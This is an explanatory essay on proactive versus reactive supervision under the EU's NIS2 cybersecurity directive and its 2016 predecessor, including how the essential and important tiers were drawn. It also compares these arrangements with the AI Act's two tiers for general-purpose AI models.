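# Proactive and reactive supervision under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, and as a model for general-purpose AI

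## What supervision before and after evidence of a breach means

In proactive supervision, a public authority checks organisations without any particular reason to suspect them of breaking a rule. In reactive supervision, it may look into an organisation only once something suggests a breach. EU legislation calls the two *ex ante* and *ex post* supervision. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law of 2022, imposes the same security duties on two groups of organisations but allows proactive checks on only one of them. Its official text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), calls organisations in that group "essential entities", and they are subject to both kinds of supervision. The others are "important entities", which are subject only to reactive supervision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also has an upper and a lower tier, for developers of general-purpose AI models, but the line between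 those tiers has different consequences.

City food inspectors supervise proactively if they visit every restaurant kitchen twice a year, whatever its reputation. They supervise reactively if they visit only after evidence of a problem, such as a diner's report of food poisoning or a newspaper photograph of mice in the pantry. The visits differ only in what prompts them, and the inspectors may use the same equipment and have the same power to order repairs in both cases. A city can also do both, so that a kitchen that passed its routine visit in March gets another in June because somebody complained. NIS2 subjects essential entities to both kinds of supervision.

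Routine visits take up inspectors' time, and a morning of the owner's, even when the kitchen turns out to be clean. Waiting for complaints saves time, but a dirty kitchen stays open until a customer falls ill or someone reports it.

The complaint in this example is a trigger, meaning the evidence or information that must exist before reactive supervision can start. NIS2 sets a low threshold. Recital 122 (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law) describes the trigger as "evidence, indication or information" that the authority itself considers to suggest a potential infringement. It can come from citizens, the press, other authorities, public sources or the authority's other work. Supervision can start before anyone has suffered harm or proved a breach, so a believable email from a former employee would presumably be enough. The harder problem is that the authority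 has to receive such information in the first place. Customers who would notice mice usually can't see an unpatched server, and the first outsider to find it may be an attacker.

Organisations may first notice the difference in their paperwork. ILR, a Luxembourg regulator that applies the NIS2 rules in a range of sectors, expects essential entities to regularly submit documents such as a risk analysis and a description of their security measures. Important entities are exempt from this routine, though ILR may ask them for more information about their security after an incident. According to Recital 122, important entities need not document their compliance systematically, and authorities have no general obligation to supervise them.

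Authorities can supervise proactively without inspecting often. Under recital 124, they may sort essential entities into risk categories and decide how often and how closely to check each category, so a low-risk essential entity could go a long time without a visit. The law determines whether an authority needs a reason before it checks, but the number of checks depends on the authority's staff and priorities.

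### Licences and lawsuits

Readers of the AI Act are likely to meet a second meaning of *ex ante*. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, uses the term for the assessment of high-risk AI systems before they enter the EU market, and *ex post* for checks on systems already there. That usage divides the two at a product's launch, while NIS2 divides them at the first sign of a breach. An unprompted security audit of a working power station would be *ex post* in Marcelin's sense and *ex ante* in the NIS2 sense.

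Proactive supervision differs from licensing. A restaurant that needs a licence cannot open until an official approves it, whereas under proactive supervision it can open without approval and keep operating unless an official intervenes. The security and reporting duties in NIS2 do not require organisations to apply for approval, though some of the organisations it covers, such as banks, need a licence under other laws. As a last resort, an authority can temporarily suspend an essential entity's authorisation, or ask a court to do so, but this is a sanction against a business that is already operating.

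Lawsuits come after an injury. A diner with food poisoning may sue the restaurant for her medical bills, and a court will then decide whether it owes her money. An inspector who follows up a complaint about a broken fridge can act before anyone falls ill, because the aim is to get the fridge repaired. Reactive supervision can therefore begin before any damage, although, like litigation, it depends on somebody noticing a problem.

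NIS2 has little to do with compensation. According to recital 128, member states need not make the individuals responsible for compliance liable for third parties' losses. Article 20 does require member states to make it possible to hold an organisation's management body liable when the organisation infringes its security duty, whether or not a third party has lost anything.

### Three things a law can vary

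A law that sorts organisations into tiers can vary their duties (what an organisation must do), their supervision (when and how an authority checks) and their penalties independently of one another. A city might hold hotel kitchens and cafés to the same hygiene rules but make unprompted visits only to the hotels. It might instead exempt the cafés from half the rules and visit both, or change only the size of the fine. "Lighter regulation" could describe any of these arrangements. The term would mislead in a comparison of NIS2 with the AI Act, because the two laws are lighter in different respects.

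### NIS2

NIS2 is a directive, which the European Commission describes as an act that sets member states a binding objective and leaves them free to choose how to reach it. Each state must then write the directive's content into its own law, a step called transposition. A regulation, by contrast, applies directly and uniformly across the EU. The transposition deadline for NIS2 was 17 October 2024. A hospital therefore follows its own country's legislation implementing NIS2, and a national body, the competent authority, supervises it. *Supervision of Entities in Scope*, a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers the two supervisory regimes in a single sentence and notes that the details depend on national legislation.

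NIS2 replaced the first NIS Directive, of 2016, which member states had also transposed unevenly. In the recitals to NIS2, the European Union complained that member states had differed widely over whom the earlier directive covered and how they implemented and supervised its duties. NIS2 also replaced the earlier directive's categories, "operators of essential services" and "digital service providers", with essential and important entities, according to *NIS 2 Essential and Important Entities*, a leaflet from the Irish cybersecurity centre, NCSC Ireland.

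The law covers eighteen sectors. Eleven count as highly critical, including energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water, digital infrastructure and public administration. The other seven are postal services, waste management, chemicals, food wholesaling and industrial food production, some kinds of manufacturing, digital platforms and research. Most organisations below medium size fall outside the law. For the rest, the tier depends largely on sector and size.

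Both tiers have two main duties. Article 21 requires them to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the networks and information systems they rely on. It lists ten minimum elements, including risk analysis, backups, incident handling, supplier security, encryption policies, staff training and multi-factor authentication. An organisation that finds it does not meet these requirements must correct the problem without undue delay, whether or not it is ever inspected.

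Article 23 requires organisations to report significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The reports go to a national incident response team or to the competent authority.

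Reactive supervision depends heavily on this second duty, since an incident report can draw an authority's attention to a company it has never looked at. An incident gives the authority a reason to ask questions, but it is not in itself a breach of the law, because attackers sometimes get into well-defended systems. The duty helps much less when a company has poor security but happens to have had no incident, or has failed to notice an intrusion.

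ILR regards the level of supervision as the main difference between the tiers, and the text of the directive supports this with one small qualification. Under Article 21, the measures an organisation must take depend on its size, its exposure to risk, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, so a regional waste company may lawfully do far less than a large grid operator. That difference follows from risk and would exist even without the tiers.

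Penalties also differ modestly. For breaches of either duty, the European Union requires national law to set a maximum fine for essential entities of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. A company with a turnover of €1 billion would therefore face a maximum fine of at least €20 million if it were essential and at least €14 million if it were important. At any company size, the lowest maximum the EU permits for important entities is 70% of the one for essential entities.

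In recital 15, the European Union explained that it split the supervision to strike a fair balance between risk-based requirements and the administrative burden of supervising compliance. Recital 122 extends this reasoning to the workload of authorities as well as companies. The EU did not claim in either recital that important entities are more likely to obey the rules, or that their failures are easier to spot from outside.

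### The AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions begin to apply in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it with the stated aim of making it simpler to implement.

Much of the Act concerns AI systems in particular uses, and national authorities enforce those parts. General-purpose AI models have their own chapter. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many other products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before they reach the market. Marcelin gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models.

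The upper tier consists of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. Systemic risks are large risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and they must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

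The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises both tiers. As Marcelin notes, it has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. NIS2, by contrast, has competent authorities in 27 member states.

The duties differ considerably between the tiers. The European Commission's *Article 53* page covers every provider (the company that places a model on the market) and is largely about documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. For systemic-risk models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds testing, risk reduction, serious-incident reporting and cybersecurity. Neither article requires a provider to obtain approval before launch, though a provider that learns its model will have high impact capabilities must tell the Commission.

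The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the same maximum penalty for all providers of general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Supervision falls somewhere in between. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, the AI Office may monitor compliance by all providers of general-purpose models, and companies that build on a model may complain about its provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may also demand documents from any provider. It must state its legal basis and purpose, but the wording does not require any sign of a problem. The European Commission's *Article 92* page permits the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, which can involve access to source code, in either tier only when the information gathered is insufficient to assess compliance. In the upper tier, it may also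 do so to investigate systemic risks. On this wording, the AI Office can supervise both tiers proactively, at least by demanding documents.

There is little practice yet to test that reading against. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office had no enforcement powers for the first year. It relied on informal exchanges with providers about how they meet their duties, which the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the formal powers date from 2 August 2026.

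| | Duties | Supervision | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Same for both tiers | Proactive and reactive for essential entities; reactive only for important entities | Lower minimum ceiling for important entities |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | More for systemic-risk models | Monitoring and document requests in both tiers; investigations of systemic risk in the upper tier only | Same ceiling for both tiers |

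If the EU copied NIS2 for general-purpose AI, the AI Office would need evidence of a possible breach before investigating providers of models without systemic risk. It could still check providers of systemic-risk models unprompted. The change might spare smaller developers some paperwork, but the AI Office would have to rely on customers, researchers or journalists to notice when a lower-tier provider had broken the rules. The EU designed the NIS2 division for organisations such as power grid operators and parcel carriers, and it is unclear whether it would suit the two tiers of general-purpose AI models.

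## Reactive supervision of digital services under the first NIS Directive, 2016 to 2020

The EU had tried purely reactive supervision of digital services before NIS2. Under the first NIS Directive, whose rules applied from May 2018, authorities could check a power company or a hospital at any time, but could act against a cloud provider, a search engine or an online marketplace only once they had evidence that it had broken the rules. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020) concluded that this reactive supervision had not worked. Its evidence leaves the cause in doubt, because most authorities did not know which digital companies they were responsible for, and many made little use of their proactive powers over other organisations.

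### The two regimes

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/1148* (2016) required each member state to identify its own operators of essential services in seven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Governments did this very unevenly. Of the 15,676 operators they reported to the European Commission, Finland reported 10,897.

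Under Article 15, authorities could demand the information they needed to assess these operators' security, including written security policies. They could also demand proof that an operator was following its policies, such as the results of an audit by the authority or a qualified auditor. They had to state the purpose of each request, but they did not need any sign of a breach. If the information or audit revealed deficiencies, they could issue binding instructions to fix them. The Commission later described these powers as *ex ante*, a term the article does not use.

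Article 17 required authorities to take "ex post supervisory measures, when provided with evidence" that a digital service provider was breaking the rules. In recital 60, the European Parliament and Council called this regime "light-touch and reactive". Authorities had "no general obligation" to supervise these companies. The evidence could come from the provider itself, another authority or a user of the service, particularly after an incident. With it, authorities could demand much the same information as from an operator and require the provider to remedy any failure, but the article did not mention audits.

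This trigger was narrower than the one in NIS2. The phrase "when provided with evidence" suggests that someone else had to bring the matter to the authority.

Operators and digital service providers also had different security duties, unlike under NIS2. Member states could set stricter requirements for operators than the directive did, but Article 16 barred them from doing so for digital service providers, which could choose the measures they considered appropriate. Micro and small digital companies were entirely exempt. A cloud provider therefore had both lighter rules and lighter supervision, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the supervision.

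Each provider answered to one member state, the one where it had its head office, for its business across the whole EU. A provider from outside the EU had to appoint a representative in one of the member states where it offered its services, and it then answered to that state.

### Why digital services got the lighter regime

The EU's main reason was risk, which the European Parliament and Council described in recital 49 as higher for operators, whose services are often essential to society and the economy, than for digital service providers. In recital 57, they added that operators have a direct link to physical infrastructure, whereas digital services typically cross borders.

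The point about borders is a good argument for one supervisor and one set of rules, since a marketplace selling all over Europe would otherwise have to satisfy a different authority in every country. But it does not justify making that supervisor wait for evidence. That requirement rested on the claim about risk, which recital 48 of the same directive gave a reason to doubt. Many businesses, including operators of essential services, depended on digital services and might have no alternative if one failed. Under these rules, an authority could audit a hospital unprompted, but not the cloud company that stored the hospital's records.

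The directive partly addressed this dependence through incident reports. If a failure at a digital service provider significantly disrupted an essential service, the operator of that service had to report it. The hospital's report could then give the authority a reason to look at the cloud company, though only after the disruption.

The technology industry welcomed the distinction and wanted governments to preserve it. On 6 July 2016, the day the EU signed the directive, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE published *Views on Transposition of the EU Network and Information Security (NIS) Directive*, its advice on writing the directive into national law. The paper described the risk from incidents at digital services as "significantly lower", a stronger phrase than the directive's own. The association urged authorities to act only *ex post*, without a general obligation to supervise, and asked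 governments not to add audits or binding instructions for digital companies.

It also argued that authorities had scarce resources and should use them where an incident would do the most damage. This is a reasonable argument for any regulator with few inspectors, since auditing an online marketplace takes time away from inspecting the electricity grid. But it holds only if the authority uses the time it saves to inspect the grid.

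DIGITALEUROPE expected operators to pass their security requirements on to suppliers, especially cloud companies, through contracts. It used this to argue for common international standards, but the expectation also suggests that customers could scrutinise a cloud company when no regulator was doing so. A large bank could probably insist on such terms, but a small hospital would have less bargaining power.

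### How the Commission evaluated the directive

The directive required the Commission to review how the rules were working. The Commission published the results in December 2020 alongside its proposal for NIS2, so it was assessing the existing rules while arguing for new ones.

Commission officials visited all 27 member states in 2019 and 2020, 12 of them virtually because of the pandemic, and analysed 231 questionnaires from the people they met. A consortium of Wavestone, ICF and the Centre for European Policy Studies ran online surveys and longer interviews in the summer of 2020. The Commission also held a public consultation, which drew about 200 replies. The European Commission gave these sample sizes:

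| | Authorities, including incident response teams | Operators of essential services | Digital service providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country visits | 117 | 136 | 18 |
| Online surveys | 46 | 49 | 9 |
| Longer interviews | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The column for digital companies is the weakest, and the survey behind it was weaker than the table suggests. According to slides from the European Commission's *Study to support the review of Directive (EU) 2016/1148* (2020), only four of the nine respondents (44%) said they were digital service providers under the directive. The others included a cybersecurity company and a supplier of secure hardware. Even in a random sample of nine, five "yes" answers would be compatible with support anywhere between about 21% and 86% in the whole population. This sample was not random, since respondents chose to take part and industry associations helped distribute the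 questionnaire, so it can show that some companies held a view but not how common that view was.

The responses from the 46 authorities are more useful because these respondents had direct experience of the regime. They came from 22 member states and the United Kingdom, according to the European Commission. Danish authorities made up 17% of them and Italian ones 13%, so the percentage of authorities giving an answer can differ from the percentage of countries. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points on a result near 70%. The survey can therefore support a claim that a complaint was widespread among authorities, but not a ranking of countries or a precise estimate.

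About a third of the 49 counted as operators were also not operators under the directive. This third included companies in sectors outside its scope, trade associations and a researcher.

The European Commission acknowledged most of these problems. It had little historical or quantitative data and relied mainly on what people told it. Time was also short, because 17 member states missed the May 2018 deadline for putting the directive into national law, and the last of them finished only in 2019. The Commission suggested that the light regime was itself one reason few digital companies responded, possibly because companies that had never heard from a regulator had little to report.

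### What it found about digital services

The European Commission concluded that *ex post* supervision "was not effective" for digital service providers because authorities had no clear overview of the companies, the rules on which country was responsible were unclear, supervision varied too much between countries, and enforcement was ineffective.

Most authorities did not know the names of the digital service providers they were responsible for supervising, and a large majority of providers faced no compliance checks. In Ireland and the Netherlands, however, the authorities knew the most relevant companies.

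Much of this ignorance came from the rules on jurisdiction. The directive did not define a head office precisely, and authorities usually relied on the national commercial register, which often had little information about parent and sister companies elsewhere in the EU. A foreign company that appointed a representative in, say, Portugal did not have to tell the Portuguese authority. Operators were less of a problem because member states had to identify them, but recital 57 said states should not identify digital service providers, on the ground that the directive applied to all of them automatically.

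Authorities also received few incident reports. In the 2019 reporting round, one member state had received 266 reports from operators, six had received one or none, and the rest had received between 2 and 31. On average, only about five member states a year reported any incidents at digital service providers. The European Commission blamed high reporting thresholds, though the EU itself had set the thresholds for digital services. An intrusion could be serious for a company's customers and still fall below them.

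Opinion on the light regime was split. The European Commission reported that 39.8% of respondents to the public consultation wanted to end it, 27.7% wanted to keep it and most of the others had no opinion. Among digital service providers, 69.2% wanted to keep it and 23.1% wanted to end it, which is consistent with nine and three companies out of 13. Most of the authorities in the separate survey considered the light regime ineffective. But only six of the 14 authorities that answered the public consultation (42.9%) disagreed that the nature of digital services and their risks justified the level of supervision.

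### What it found about operators

Authorities had far more freedom to check operators, but they seldom used it. During its country visits, the European Commission found that many member states did not formally require operators to submit their security policies. It was even less common for authorities to check systematically whether companies complied. Most authorities preferred to raise awareness and cooperate with companies rather than audit them. Most audited companies had arranged the audit themselves, for reasons not directly linked to the directive.

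Penalties were even rarer. The Commission wrote in its summary that authorities "almost never" applied them. In the detailed evaluation, it wrote that member states had never done so, and it knew of no case against any public or private body, although it knew of instances where the directive would have allowed a penalty. Many penalties would have been small anyway, since the maximum ranged from about €1,400 in one country to €5 million in another, with a median of around €100,000. Some countries used a percentage of turnover instead.

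In the survey of 46 authorities, 70% considered their supervisory powers effective only "to some or to a moderate extent". This is mild criticism, because a moderate extent was the second-highest answer on the survey's usual scale. The figure covers supervision in general, so it cannot show whether authorities were more dissatisfied with the reactive regime than with the proactive one.

In the same survey, 63% of respondents said they had too few staff and 50% said they lacked the resources to do their work effectively. According to the European Commission, some countries had hired nobody for the new law and had added it to the workload of existing employees. Authorities also struggled to match the salaries cybersecurity specialists could earn elsewhere.

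### Was waiting for evidence the problem?

Two of the Commission's three reasons concern whom an authority supervises and have little to do with when it may act. If the EU had given authorities proactive powers over digital services in 2016 and changed nothing else, most authorities would still not have known which providers to inspect.

The third reason, uneven supervision and weak enforcement, applied equally to operators. Authorities knew who the operators were and could demand documents from them without suspecting a breach, but in most countries they still did not check systematically. This suggests that staff and priorities limited supervision at least as much as the law did. It also weakens the industry's argument about scarce resources, because authorities did not use the time they saved on digital companies to carry out many audits of power grids and hospitals. They may have spent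 it on other useful work, such as identifying operators.

The reactive rule was partly to blame, because it discouraged authorities from finding out which companies they supervised. The European Commission reported that authorities were cautious about contacting digital companies, even to establish which country was responsible for them, because they had no general obligation to supervise them. Authorities also had few staff, so they gave priority to operators of essential services. Not knowing which digital companies they supervised made it harder for authorities to react when something went wrong.

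A legislature could break this link by requiring every digital company to register with an authority and lowering the threshold for reporting incidents, while still making the authority wait for evidence before investigating. The EU had not tried that combination by 2020, so the evaluation cannot show whether it would have worked. Ireland and the Netherlands came closest, since their authorities knew the main companies, but the Commission did not report whether they supervised those companies any better. Britain's later change to the same regime is another case.

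It is also unclear what would have counted as effective supervision. A reactive regime is meant to leave most companies unchecked, so the large number of unchecked companies does not by itself prove failure. The regime fails if companies break the rules and no evidence of it reaches the authority. Nobody measured how often that happened, and doing so would have been difficult without inspecting a sample of companies that were not under suspicion.

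The little evidence on security itself does not favour either regime. The European Commission reported that respondents to its public consultation rated the resilience of digital services as medium to high, with cloud services highest. Among the sectors under proactive supervision, they rated banking high, and transport, health and drinking water lowest. These are opinions, and the digital companies rated their own sector more generously than others did. The sectors also differed in money, expertise and earlier regulation, so the ratings are weak evidence of what supervision achieved.

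The Commission's better argument against the light regime was that by 2020 hospitals, energy companies and other operators relied heavily on cloud services, and the pandemic had increased that reliance. The EU had justified reactive supervision in 2016 by the lower risk from digital services. If that was no longer true of cloud providers, they belonged under the stricter regime, regardless of how well authorities had carried out the light one or whether it could work well for other companies. When the Commission drew up its options for reform, it therefore had to reconsider which companies belonged in which group, as well as how authorities should supervise them.

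## How the line between essential and important entities was drawn, 2020 to 2022

In December 2020, the Commission proposed using size to decide which organisations NIS2 would cover and sector to decide their tier. In the directive that the EU adopted two years later, the tier also depends on size, so many medium-sized organisations that would have received proactive supervision under the proposal now receive only reactive supervision. National governments made this change in the Council.

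### The Commission's options

In its impact assessment, the European Commission considered four options. The first two were to do nothing and to publish more guidance on the 2016 directive. It dropped the second early because previous guidance had done little to make national practices more consistent.

Its third option, numbered 2, was to amend the directive. The law would have covered more sectors, such as waste water, food and postal services, but governments would still have chosen the individual operators, using harmonised thresholds. Cloud providers and other digital companies would have moved to proactive supervision.

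The Commission preferred option 3, a new directive. It would cover the same additional sectors, but instead of governments selecting organisations, a "size-cap rule" would automatically cover every medium-sized or large organisation in a listed sector and exempt most smaller ones. The directive would also introduce the two tiers and a minimum list of powers for authorities.

The Commission compared whole packages, so its figures are of little use for judging supervision alone. Option 2 had no size cap and largely abolished reactive supervision, while option 3 had a size cap and a large reactive tier. The Commission did not estimate the cost of combining a size cap with proactive supervision for everyone, which would have shown how much the reactive tier saved.

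### Size as a proxy for importance

Under the 2016 directive, governments had chosen operators by criteria such as the number of users or other sectors' dependence on the service, and the results were very uneven. One member state named every hospital and doctor's practice, while five others named one health operator or none.

A company can apply a size rule using its own payroll and accounts, and will get much the same answer in every country. The Commission conceded that size was not necessarily "an ideal stand-alone criterion" for an organisation's importance, but called it "a meaningful proxy". The AI Act uses training computation in the same way, as an easily checked substitute for a quality that is hard to measure.

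The Commission offered little evidence that larger companies are more important. It reported that 67% of the authorities it surveyed thought a general obligation above a certain size could improve the selection of companies. That is a good reason to think the rule would be easier to run, but the Commission did not ask the authorities whether a company with 300 employees matters more than one with 100.

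Sector-specific thresholds, such as the number of beds in a hospital or the output of a power plant, might have measured importance more directly. The Commission rejected them because many governments already used such thresholds, so the new law would have preserved part of the system it was meant to replace. The Commission also expected long negotiations over the numbers. These practical objections do not imply that staff numbers are a better measure of importance.

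The proposal made exceptions for small organisations that matter a great deal, such as a country's only provider of a service. These exceptions brought back some of the national judgement that the size cap was meant to remove, but in far fewer cases.

### Why reactive supervision survived

The Commission found reactive supervision ineffective for digital services but moved only some of them to proactive supervision. Cloud providers joined energy, transport, banking, health and water in the essential tier because so many operators depended on them. Online marketplaces and search engines stayed under reactive supervision as important entities. That tier also included social networks, food companies, waste management, postal services, chemicals and much of manufacturing.

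Its main argument for keeping a reactive tier was the workload. The Commission estimated that the new directive would cover about 110,000 organisations, 67,000 of them essential and 43,000 important, with the important ones supervised reactively. Most of the important entities, roughly 31,000, would be manufacturers other than chemical companies. The Commission's evaluation had no evidence on how reactive cybersecurity supervision had worked for such businesses.

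The Commission did not explain why this supervision would work better for factories than it had for search engines. It addressed some of the causes of the earlier failure by clarifying which country was responsible for each digital company and having ENISA keep a register of those that operate across borders. But governments would not have had to list the other organisations above the size cap, so an authority might have known no more about its chemical companies than it had about its search engines.

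Negotiators later closed much of this gap. Under recital 18 of the adopted text, as published on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *NIS2* page, member states should list the organisations in both tiers and collect their contact details and internet address ranges, so organisations supervised reactively should also be registered.

### The estimates

The Commission expected authorities to need 20 to 30% more resources under option 3, compared with 30 to 40% under option 2. Authorities typically had 15 to 20% of their staff working on supervision. If they spent the whole increase on supervisors, they would have two to three times as many, but they would be responsible for about seven times as many organisations as governments had identified under the 2016 directive. Telecoms and broadcasting companies, which already had their own security rules, account for up to 45,000 of the 110,000 organisations,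 but even without them the number would rise fourfold. The Commission's resource estimate is plausible only if authorities leave most important entities alone most of the time.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2020) estimated that companies' security spending would rise over the first few years by at most 22% in newly covered sectors and 12% in those already covered. The full report gives 22% as an average, and 25% for medium-sized companies in new sectors.

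The European Commission based the 22% on past growth in worldwide spending on information security, not on what the law would require. That spending had grown by about 22% between 2017 and 2020, and the Commission assumed that spending in newly covered sectors would grow as much over three to four years. It said this was probably an overestimate because the figure attributed all the growth to the directive. The 12% was slightly above a pre-pandemic forecast by the research firm Gartner.

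The increase in security spending is small for most companies. The Commission estimated that it would rise from 0.52% of turnover to 0.63% in the new sectors, or by €110,000 a year for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The figures in the Commission's own examples are much higher, apparently because of a mistake. It put the increase for an average waste company at €260,000, but seems to have calculated this from the full 0.63%, which is the company's total security spending. An increase of 0.11 percentage points would be about €45,000.

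The estimated benefits are harder to believe. The Commission reported that option 3 would reduce the cost of incidents by €11.3 billion over ten years, and option 2 by €8.3 billion. The consultants who modelled these figures started from about 450 incidents in critical infrastructure in 2019, at €4.63 million each. They took the cost of a single incident from a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, where €4.63 million was the median cost of cybercrime over a whole year. At a constant 450 incidents a year, the total cost over ten years would be about €21 billion, so the directive would have to prevent more than half of the damage to save €11.3 billion. That share would be smaller if incidents became more frequent.

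The saving also looks small next to the spending. With the mistake corrected, the newly covered sectors for which the Commission gave figures would be spending about €5 billion more a year by the end of the period, against an average saving of €1.1 billion a year. This leaves little support for the Commission's conclusion that the benefits would be proportionate to the spending and in some sectors considerably exceed it. It does not prove that the reform cost more than it was worth, because much of the spending would have happened anyway and the model left out most incidents outside critical infrastructure. The estimates also do not separate essential from important entities, so they do not show how much a company saves by being in the lower tier.

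### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board criticised

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, reviewed a draft of the NIS2 assessment in November 2020. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2020) was "positive with reservations" but noted "significant shortcomings". The draft did not explain what success would look like, left out some options and did not analyse costs in enough depth. The Board wanted more options for supervision and better estimates for medium-sized companies.

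The Board also asked what distinguished an "essential" sector from an "important" one, which criteria the Commission had used and whether there were alternatives. It asked the Commission to justify why the draft had given stakeholders' opinions more weight than evidence such as how heavily a sector relied on digital technology.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) described the Board's verdict as "a positive opinion with comments" and stated that the assessment had been adjusted to address them. The final assessment gave equal weight to five criteria for adding a sector: national policies, stakeholders' views, digital intensity, dependence between sectors and importance during the pandemic. But these criteria did not determine the tiers, since postal services and manufacturing met all five and were classed as important,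 while waste water met three and was classed as essential. There may be good reasons for this, since untreated sewage can contaminate drinking water. But the Commission's general explanation was that important sectors matter to society but are less vital than essential ones, which restates the distinction the Board had asked it to explain.

The estimated saving also changed after the review, rising from €8.6 billion in the draft to €11.3 billion four weeks later, although the headline estimates of extra spending stayed the same.

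### From sector to size

The Commission's proposal listed the essential sectors in one annex and the important sectors in another. Once an organisation was above the size cap, its size did not affect its category, so a heating company with 60 employees would have been essential and a carmaker with 60,000 would have been important.

Governments, whose own authorities would have to do the supervising, disliked how many organisations the law would cover. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which set out their joint position, described this as their main concern from the start, particularly because of the size cap.

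Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, introduced size as a criterion for the tiers. On 13 September it circulated the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise proposal on the scope of the NIS 2 Directive* (2021), which drew on written comments from member states. It merged the two annexes and made all large organisations essential and medium-sized ones important, whatever their sector, unless a government decided otherwise or a special rule applied. The stated aims included more harmonisation, better risk management and "the necessary proportionality". The draft also let authorities rank essential entities by risk and described in broad terms what could trigger reactive supervision. Both provisions survive in the recitals of NIS2.

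The presidency's reasoning only loosely matches the governments' complaint. A medium-sized energy company moved to the lower tier is still covered by the law, but the authority no longer has to check it routinely. The draft also moved large factories and food companies up a tier, which would have added to authorities' work.

Parliament kept the Commission's two lists, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *Harmonising cyber protection across Europe* (2022). The trade association preferred them to the Council's version, which it said made the tiers less transparent and gave governments too much discretion. This is a fair criticism of the power to move individual companies between tiers, but a size threshold leaves little room for discretion.

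Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in May 2022 that kept the size cap, according to a Council press release on Wired-Gov. The adopted directive combines the two approaches. It restores the Commission's annexes and also takes size into account.

| Organisation | Commission, December 2020 | Council presidency, September 2021 | NIS2 as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, in a highly critical sector (Annex I) | Essential | Essential | Essential |
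| Medium-sized, in a highly critical sector (Annex I) | Essential | Important | Important |
| Large, in another listed sector (Annex II) | Important | Essential | Important |
| Medium-sized, in another listed sector (Annex II) | Important | Important | Important |

Apart from special cases, an organisation now has to be both large and in a highly critical sector to be essential, so fewer organisations qualify than under either earlier version. This suits authorities with few inspectors. Recital 15 refers to size as one sign of how critical an organisation is, but does not explain why unprompted checks should depend on it.

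The best argument for drawing the line by size is that a large company's failure usually affects more people, so a day spent inspecting one protects more of them. But large companies also tend to have better security already. In the Eurostat figures that the European Commission cited, 93% of large companies required strong passwords, compared with 85% of medium-sized ones, and 70% did formal risk assessments, compared with 28% of small ones. Size may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much damage a breach would cause, but not to where an inspector would find one.

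### How to classify an organisation

The final rule, in Article 3 of NIS2, takes its size definitions from a 2003 Commission recommendation. An organisation is large if it has at least 250 staff, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. It is at least medium-sized if it has at least 50 staff, or if both financial figures exceed €10 million. The reform proposed in January 2026 would add another threshold to these.

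The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's chart *NIS-2 Scope* simplifies this by using turnover alone. A company with 200 staff, a turnover of €60 million and a balance sheet of €30 million would look large on the chart but is medium-sized under the recommendation. Companies in a group may also have to count the staff and turnover of their sister companies, although recital 16 lets member states disregard these if the company's computer systems and services are independent.

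Leaving aside regional and local government, which have rules of their own, the procedure is as follows:

1. **Some organisations are essential whatever their size.** These are central government bodies, registries for top-level domains such as .fr, providers of the domain name system (which translates web addresses into numerical ones) and "qualified" trust service providers, which have official approval to issue electronic signatures and similar proofs of identity. Organisations that a government has identified as critical under a separate EU directive on physical and other non-cyber threats are also essential.
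2. **A government can designate others as essential.** It may do so for an organisation of any size in a listed sector if it is the only provider of a vital service, if its failure could seriously affect public safety or health or spread to other sectors, or if it has particular national or regional importance. A government may also keep its former operators of essential services in this tier.
3. **Large organisations in Annex I are essential.** So are medium-sized telecoms companies.
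4. **Other medium-sized and large organisations in either annex are important.** This tier also includes small telecoms companies, small trust service providers without qualified status and any small organisation that a government designates as important.
5. **Everyone else is outside the directive.**

A hospital with 900 staff is an essential entity because it is large and health is in Annex I. A carmaker with 40,000 staff is only an important entity because car manufacturing is in Annex II, though the presidency's draft would have made the carmaker essential. A domain name system provider with 12 staff is essential despite its size, because a failure there could make many websites unreachable.

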